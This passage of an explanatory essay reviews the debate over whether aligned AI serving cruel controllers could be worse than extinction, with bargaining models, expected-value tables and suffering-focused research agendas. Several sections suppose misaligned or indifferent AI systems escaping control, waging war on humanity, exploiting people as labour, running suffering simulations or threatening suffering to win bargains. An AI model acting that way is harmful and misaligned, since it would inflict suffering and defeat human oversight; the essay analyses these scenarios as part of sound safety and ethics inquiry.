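Zach Stein-Perlman questioned whether Putin would reflect at all, since people dislike changing their minds and might ignore an AI that told them they were wrong. Putin could also make himself more intelligent without questioning his values. Habryka replied that over centuries a person would have to work hard to stay the same. But he conceded that most worlds where Putin ends up in power would be "much dumber" than the one in the essay, and that his argument doesn't cover them. This is a large concession, because a controller who never reflects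 will give the AI the wishes he has now.

Part of the dispute was about whether a good future could justify one person's torture. One commenter would prefer no future to a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka asked another critic to consider a wonderful life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, which most people would presumably accept. The critic answered that the comparison treats endless torture as many brief moments added together. It also assumes that other people's happiness can outweigh one person's agony in the way that the rest of a person's life can outweigh a bad moment.

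### The order in which a person learns and changes

The LessWrong user Viliam replied to Habryka in May 2026 with *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*. Viliam imagines giving Hitler perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If Hitler gets the knowledge first, he learns that Jews didn't cause the things he blamed on them, and he drops his antisemitism. If he gets the control first, he worries that learning might change him, so he hardcodes his Nazi ideals.

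Learning first may not be safer, because a biased person may misread what he learns, and removing the bias already means changing how his mind works. One commenter under Viliam's post objected that Hitler would have no reason to hardcode a hatred that rested on a false belief about a conspiracy, since the hatred was only a means to other ends. Someone replied, suggesting that the hatred might remain as a preference because people enjoy feeling superior.

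Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky meant CEV to consider every path a person's reflection might take. Yudkowsky called the variation between these paths "spread", and the AI would look for what they have in common. This helps if an AI carries out his procedure, although somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the paths where Hitler ends up kind and those where he ends up cruel. It doesn't help with a real dictator, who would learn and change in one particular order.

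Viliam also described a precaution for people who can edit their own minds. Viliam's future self would have to persuade the present one before removing certain safeguards. The precaution is sensible for a decent person, but a cruel person could use it to stay cruel.

### How many people would still want others to suffer?

The people in this debate had no survey of what anyone would want after such a process, so they guessed, and they were guessing about different things.

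| Who guessed | What they were estimating | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Chance that Putin has an active preference for torture | About 3% |
| Viliam | Share of people who would value others' suffering for its own sake, even with godlike powers | 5% to 50% |
| A commenter replying to Viliam | Share of people with more sadism than empathy when nothing threatens them | About 1% |
| The same commenter | Chance that a person who gained absolute power would be like this | About 10% |
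| Another commenter replying to Viliam | Share of people who would want large-scale suffering after reflection | Under 5% |

Even a 1% risk is frightening if one person controls the AI. But most of these guesses are far too low to support Sauer's claim that such outcomes are "all but guaranteed".

An essay on ideological fanaticism, which commenters discussed under Habryka's essay, gives much larger numbers. By Habryka's account, it counts more than 500 million fanatics worldwide, including 200 to 250 million Christians. It measures fanaticism by support for ideological violence. Habryka objected that it also describes fanatics as people who defend their ideology at all costs and can't be reformed, and that hardly any of those millions fit this description. Most people give up fanatical views when the people around them do. One defender of the essay agreed that the figure for Christians was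 too high under the strict description, but guessed that perhaps a quarter of those counted would fit it.

These figures are weak evidence for or against Sauer's premise, because people can support violence for a cause without wanting their enemies to suffer forever, and can believe in hell without wanting anyone to go there.

The historical evidence is mixed. One commenter under Viliam's post looked informally at a few hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure, and judged that about half had ruled fairly well. The rest served the nobles around them and ignored the commoners, which is neglect rather than sadism. A commenter under Habryka's essay cited Stalin and the Kim dynasty as rulers who became more brutal once the checks on their power disappeared. Neither case shows what a ruler would do in complete safety, since a dictator with few formal checks can still fear a coup.

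Viliam expects cruel people to be more common among the powerful, because people on the way up often have to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity. A commenter replied that a politician may need to be willing to hurt rivals, but one who enjoys it will waste effort on it and find it harder to keep allies. The commenter compared this to baseball, where players have to run, but a love of running doesn't make anyone good at the sport, and time spent on running leaves less for hitting. The commenter accepted that sadists might seek power as an outlet, which seems a better reason for worry than the idea that cruelty helps people win.

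### Would giving everyone a say prevent it?

Yudkowsky's proposal would give a say even to the people a tyrant hates, but Thomas Cederborg argues that this may not protect them. He examines a version of CEV in which every person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. They have to bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each side's chance of winning set by its votes, although there is no lottery. Without this rule, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

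Suppose that a fraction f of humanity are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. Let M be how bad the heretics would find this, and L how bad they would find some lesser punishment. If the fanatics vote for the maximum, the heretics' delegates must reckon with an expected harm of f × M. They will therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment whenever

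L < f × M

If one person in a thousand were a fanatic, the heretics would accept any outcome less than a thousandth as bad as the worst one a superintelligence could invent. Such an outcome could still be far worse than anything in history. So Cederborg's argument works even if Sauer is wrong about most people, as long as a small minority wants others to suffer.

The fanatics also have to prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, and Cederborg assumes that they would. Their leverage comes entirely from a lottery that never happens, so if they refused every deal, the heretics could outvote them.

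One commenter objected that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for anyone. If the lesser punishment is close to that limit, the maximum is hardly any worse, and the heretics have no reason to give in. Cederborg replied that a superintelligence could always find something much worse than people can comprehend. Even if there is a limit, the heretics would still give in to milder punishments, because L could be well below the limit and still satisfy the inequality. The commenter accepted that the design was probably wrong.

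Less extreme hatred would also strengthen a delegate's bargaining position. Cederborg imagines a man called Steve who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for extra resources or influence. The worse the punishment he wants, the more the other delegates will give him to drop it. An animal rights activist who wanted to punish meat-eaters would have more bargaining power than one who only wanted animals to stop suffering.

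Cederborg proposes giving people control over wishes that concern them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless the preference expressed concern for his well-being or Steve agreed to let the AI consider it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extends the criticism to any AI that does what a group wants. But Cederborg's rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults, so the new digital minds in Sauer's scenario would have to rely on those people to care about them.

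## Would it follow that alignment work should be opposed?

One commenter on the essay thought that even if an aligned AI might well lead to something terrible, as Sauer argues, most of the argument would still be missing. The commenter wrote that Sauer treats "rolling the dice" as worse than certain extinction but doesn't make a convincing case that the extremely bad outcomes are likely. Whether alignment work should be opposed also depends on who would control the AI, how good the good outcomes could be and how likely they are.

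A small calculation shows how these quantities fit together. Give extinction a value of 0, a good future a value of +1 and a hell a value of −k, so that k is the number of good futures it would take to make up for one hell. Assume for now that an unaligned AI kills everyone and causes no further suffering. If people try to align AI instead, the expected value is

P(good) − k × P(hell)

Any remaining chance of extinction adds nothing. Trying is therefore better than certain extinction when

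P(good) > k × P(hell)

Suppose an attempt at alignment has a 50% chance of leading to a good future, a 1% chance of leading to a hell and a 49% chance of ending in extinction anyway.

| k | Expected value of trying | P(hell) must be below (if P(good) is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.49 | 50% |
| 100 | −0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | about −10,000 | 1 in 2 million |

With these odds, the answer changes at k = 50. If hells were "all but guaranteed", as Sauer writes, extinction would be the better outcome even at k = 1, and agreeing with that would not require an unusual moral view.

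### How many good futures would make up for one hell?

In an example from Sotala and Gloor, classical utilitarians would consider 10^20 happy lives as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, so k is 1 for futures of equal size and intensity. They can still disagree about intensity. Evolution seems to have made pain stronger than pleasure, because one bad injury can permanently end an animal's chances of reproducing. One LessWrong commenter expects people to redesign their minds to feel far more pleasure, which would bring k back down. But misery may be easier to mass-produce, because a dystopia can be monotonous and lonely, while most people would want freedom and contact with reality in a utopia.

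In a podcast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a gamble between the best possible future and the worst. He thought the chance of the best future would probably have to be between 50% and 99% for the gamble to be as good as an empty universe. That corresponds to a k between 1 and 99, so the result of the example in the table depends on where k falls in that range.

Suffering-focused ethics raises k or rules out any finite value. Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, which raises k by an amount they have to choose. For people who believe that nothing can make up for torture, no finite k is large enough, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of hell outweighs any chance of utopia.

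Others think it is good to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people. They would value most of the good future at about 0 instead of +1, which has a similar effect. But many of them would object to killing the eight billion people alive now, so they can't value extinction at 0.

One commenter rejected Sauer's ranking, writing that extreme suffering isn't worse than extinction. On this view k is zero or negative, and any chance of a good future justifies attempting alignment. The commenter gave no reason, and the view is hard to reconcile with some people's choice to die to escape severe illness.

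Someone unsure about k might prefer survival because it leaves time to think. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that researches s-risks, describes this argument and a reply to it. The reply is that people may also have lost control in a future full of suffering, so they couldn't act on what they concluded. The argument for survival is strongest for futures where many people still have a say.

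### Would an indifferent AI cause no suffering?

The calculation so far has given Sauer a large advantage, because it treats an unaligned AI as a quick death followed by nothing. Let Q be the chance that an unaligned AI causes a hell as well. Trying to align AI is then worthwhile when

P(good) > k × (P(hell) − Q)

If Q is as large as P(hell), any chance of a good future is enough to favour alignment, however large k is. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for torture should pick whichever AI is less likely to cause it, and that may not be the paperclip maximizer.

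Sotala and Gloor describe two ways in which an indifferent AI could cause suffering on a huge scale. In the first, the AI might build worker robots or software agents and control them through pain if that proved most efficient, as it apparently did in animal evolution. These workers, called suffering subroutines, might not even get pleasure in return. They cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight or attack, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI designing workers for obedience might use only the negative ones.

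The AI might also run detailed simulations of people to study their psychology, or of evolution to estimate how common alien civilisations are. If the simulated creatures could feel, they might go through all the suffering of natural history, and the AI would have no reason to spare them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

Sauer gives two replies. The first is that if suffering subroutines are useful, every kind of AI will use them. Even an aligned AI would, because most people don't even care about animals, "let alone some process". Sauer also doubts that these subroutines are useful. An AI with full control would do better to eliminate processes that suffer, since they would dislike its plans and try to thwart them.

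Neither reply is sufficient. The first holds only if an aligned AI would use such processes as freely as a paperclip maximizer does, but its owners would need only a little concern to prefer a painless method that takes slightly more resources. The second is insufficient because a process can suffer without resisting. The pain of a burned hand makes a person more careful, not rebellious, and simulated creatures wouldn't know whom to resist. Sauer accepts that if the processes are useful, only preventing AGI would avoid s-risks, but that would be a reason to oppose AGI, not to oppose aligning it.

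Tomasik, whose work on near misses supports part of Sauer's case, isn't sure that near misses cause more suffering overall than paperclip maximizers. On his website Reducing Suffering, he suggests that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind would cause enormous suffering, but might still reflect human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies. A paperclip maximizer would have no such values limiting what it simulated. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than an aligned AI would. But he thinks AIs resembling his sign-flip case, even if very unlikely, might be bad enough to make near misses worse overall.

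Sauer also assumes that the killing would be quick. *Less Capable Misaligned ASIs Imply More Suffering*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, disputes this for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is only just strong enough to beat humanity. A very powerful AI might win within hours, but a weaker one would have to fight a long war by crude methods, and afterwards it might need people as labour or as parts of systems it couldn't yet build. The essay compares this with farming, where people keep animals in terrible conditions because they can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply without them. An AI with a distorted preference about people might likewise use real people until it could make substitutes.

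One commenter replied that this doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is to make people suffer. The essay also leaves open whether the substitutes could feel. The wars and forced labour it describes would involve the people on one planet, for as long as the AI needed them, so they would add little to Q if a hell means suffering on a cosmic scale. But they undermine Sauer's remark that a paperclip maximizer merely kills people who would have died within a century anyway.

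### What if digital minds can't suffer?

Much of this depends on whether software can feel anything. A commenter on Sauer's essay argued that it can't, because a classical computer cannot bind its separate operations into a unified experience. The commenter worried about s-risks in general but regarded digital minds as a contradiction in terms. Another commenter compared the current study of consciousness to alchemy in the 1400s, with no agreed theory to settle the question.

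*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It traces drives and feelings to biological evolution, finds no equivalent in large language models and concludes that AIs cannot suffer. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in 2026 that language models have a measurable internal structure that distinguishes experiences they find good from those they find bad. This structure affects their behaviour and becomes more coherent in larger models. The finding counts against the claim that language models have nothing like values, although a system could have consistent preferences without feeling anything. The evolutionary argument also gives little reason to think that an uploaded human brain could not suffer, since the upload would copy the drives that evolution produced.

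If the objection is right, there would be no suffering subroutines, no mind crime and none of the trillions of digital victims in Sauer's essay, and the body would again limit how much pain a victim could feel. A tyrant could still keep living people alive to hurt them, and a civilisation could still spread factory farms or wild animals to other planets, but far fewer minds would be involved than the 10^25 digital minds a single star might support. Good futures would shrink too, because happy digital minds would be just as impossible. The objection therefore removes much of Q as well as much of P(hell), which lowers the stakes without showing that alignment is worth the risk.

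### What would opposition achieve?

Mauricio's third objection to Sauer was that working against alignment could backfire even if a world with aligned AI were bad. If people who worry about extreme suffering become known for wanting everyone dead, they will lose support and goodwill. If somebody then aligned AI, the people in power would be less likely to listen to their advice on preventing suffering. A failed campaign against alignment would therefore raise P(hell). Mauricio said that most people who focus on preventing extreme suffering are persuaded by arguments like this not to work against alignment, and that some even work towards it.

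He added that humanity might reduce more suffering by trading with other worlds that contain a lot of it, which it couldn't do if it lost control of this one. The idea is that distant civilisations could cooperate without contact, by each predicting what the other would do. When a reader asked about this, he pointed to two essays he hadn't yet read closely. The point about goodwill is much stronger, since it depends only on ordinary politics.

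Mauricio's description of Sauer's plan as trying "to kill everyone" goes too far, because Sauer promised only to oppose measures that make aligned AI more likely. But that opposition probably wouldn't bring about the clean extinction Sauer prefers. AI companies want products that do as they are told, so they would keep trying to align their models even if every safety-minded researcher resigned. Their attempts might be less careful, which could lead to near misses.

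### Clippy's modest proposal

In "Clippy's modest proposal", the LessWrong user Daphne_W reached a conclusion close to Sauer's, but for a different reason. Daphne_W started from Yudkowsky's view that humanity has almost no chance of aligning AI, and argued that if good worlds are that unlikely, making them slightly more likely is "practically pointless". People should instead try to turn bad worlds into neutral ones, in which everyone is dead but nobody suffers, according to Daphne_W.

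In Daphne_W's example, delaying AI by ten years might raise the chance of a good world from 10^-10 to 10^-8, while pursuing Clippy might lower the chance of a bad world from 10^-4 to 10^-6. Even at k = 1, the reduction in bad worlds is worth 10,000 times as much as the increase in good ones. Daphne_W accepted that the argument fails for anyone less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

Critics doubted that people could choose a neutral AI so easily. One thought that checking whether an AI was neutral would be as hard as checking whether it was friendly, because even a paperclip maximizer might find a use for threats or cruelty. Daphne_W answered that programmers can already write a program that fills a simple grid world with tiles, but not one that follows human values there. This supports the claim that a neutral goal is easier to specify, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence with that goal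 would avoid using suffering as a means, which is what Q measures. The critic who raised this objection also called creating a neutral AI "a very evil act", even if doing so had the highest expected value.

Sauer's and Daphne_W's arguments can't simply be added together, because Sauer mainly fears an AI that faithfully serves bad people, which requires alignment to work, while Daphne_W's argument depends on alignment being almost impossible. The more pessimistic someone is about the technical problem, the less they need to worry about obedient AI, and the more they should expect the remaining bad outcomes to come from near misses or indifferent AI.

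### Between extinction and ordinary alignment work

Another critic told Daphne_W that people could delay AGI without building Clippy, and that five or ten more years might be enough to solve alignment. A commenter similarly asked Sauer whether the better conclusion was to stop anyone from building more advanced AI, but doubted that this would happen.

Suffering risks may strengthen the case for delay. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* imagines an ageing leader who favours rapid progress in the hope of living long enough to live forever. He may accept a risk of death, since he will die anyway, but not a risk that he and his children will suffer under the resulting AI. *Less Capable Misaligned ASIs Imply More Suffering* recommends postponing any alignment failure until AI is strong enough to win quickly. A weak AI that rebelled and lost might instead frighten people into taking precautions, though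 the essay leaves open how likely they would be to use such a warning well.

People can also distinguish between kinds of alignment work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, which supports Sauer's concern. But they think alignment methods without this effect are possible in principle, and they recommend measures to keep AI under control and, above all, good governance. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods as a toolkit, yet rejects a halt to alignment research because badly aligned models already harm people and more autonomous ones could do much worse. Sauer would grant those harms and still call them the lesser evil, so this argument supports continuing only for people with a moderate k.

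Organisations that work on suffering risks have not adopted Sauer's policy, though they share some of the worries behind it. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that better alignment could help malevolent people, make near misses more likely or produce an AI that tries to spread life without preventing its suffering. It concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing suffering risks. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an earlier essay for people whose main priority is preventing suffering, is more favourable, calling alignment probably positive, especially with certain precautions.

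*Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the worry that safety work prevents extinction and so leaves more people and AIs around to suffer or cause suffering. One commenter replied that nobody can predict such distant effects well, so even suffering-focused people should want humanity to survive and think carefully before it does anything permanent.

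The Center on Long-Term Risk now works directly on preventing the worst outcomes. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* states that if AIs end up misaligned, the charity would rather they were indifferent to people than malicious. Sauer has the same preference, but the charity acts on it by studying how language models acquire traits such as spite and sadism, and how to prevent this. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its staff contributed to the original work on emergent misalignment and led work on "inoculation prompting". In this technique, developers tell a model during training to produce the bad behaviour they expect in the data, so that it learns to follow an instruction rather than to behave badly in general. The staff have also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. According to *A Case for Model Persona Research*, preventing malicious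 personas should reduce the risk of extinction as well as the risk of suffering.

The charity's other programme concerns conflict between AIs, which might threaten to create suffering to get their way. It studies what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls safe Pareto improvements, changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side better off whatever strategy each started with. One example is giving an AI a harmless extra goal, so that an enemy threatens that goal instead of the people the AI cares about. For 2026 the charity planned to turn this research into practical requests to AI companies, and to look for ways its own proposals could backfire. It needs those companies' cooperation, as Mauricio's objection would suggest. Its *2025 Plans* describe AI laboratories and the wider safety community as the route for many promising technical measures against s-risks.

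Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a modest fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. They warn against making that goal the reduction of suffering, because rival AIs could then create suffering to blackmail it.

None of this technical work determines what a well-aligned AI's owners will want. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, July 2026) argues that aligning powerful AI with today's values could make today's moral failings permanent. An AI that had escaped human control but kept those values might expand factory farming or replicate lives full of chronic pain. The paper doesn't conclude that people should leave AI unaligned. It recommends that governments and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally on compassionate values. Similarly,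 *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2026) recommends that researchers check whether existing AI policies would also reduce suffering, including that of animals and possibly of AI systems.

If such values spread, they would reduce P(hell) without requiring anyone's extinction, and they address Sauer's complaint that most people have someone whose suffering they ignore. But people who care about more kinds of creature might also create more of them, and some could have miserable lives.
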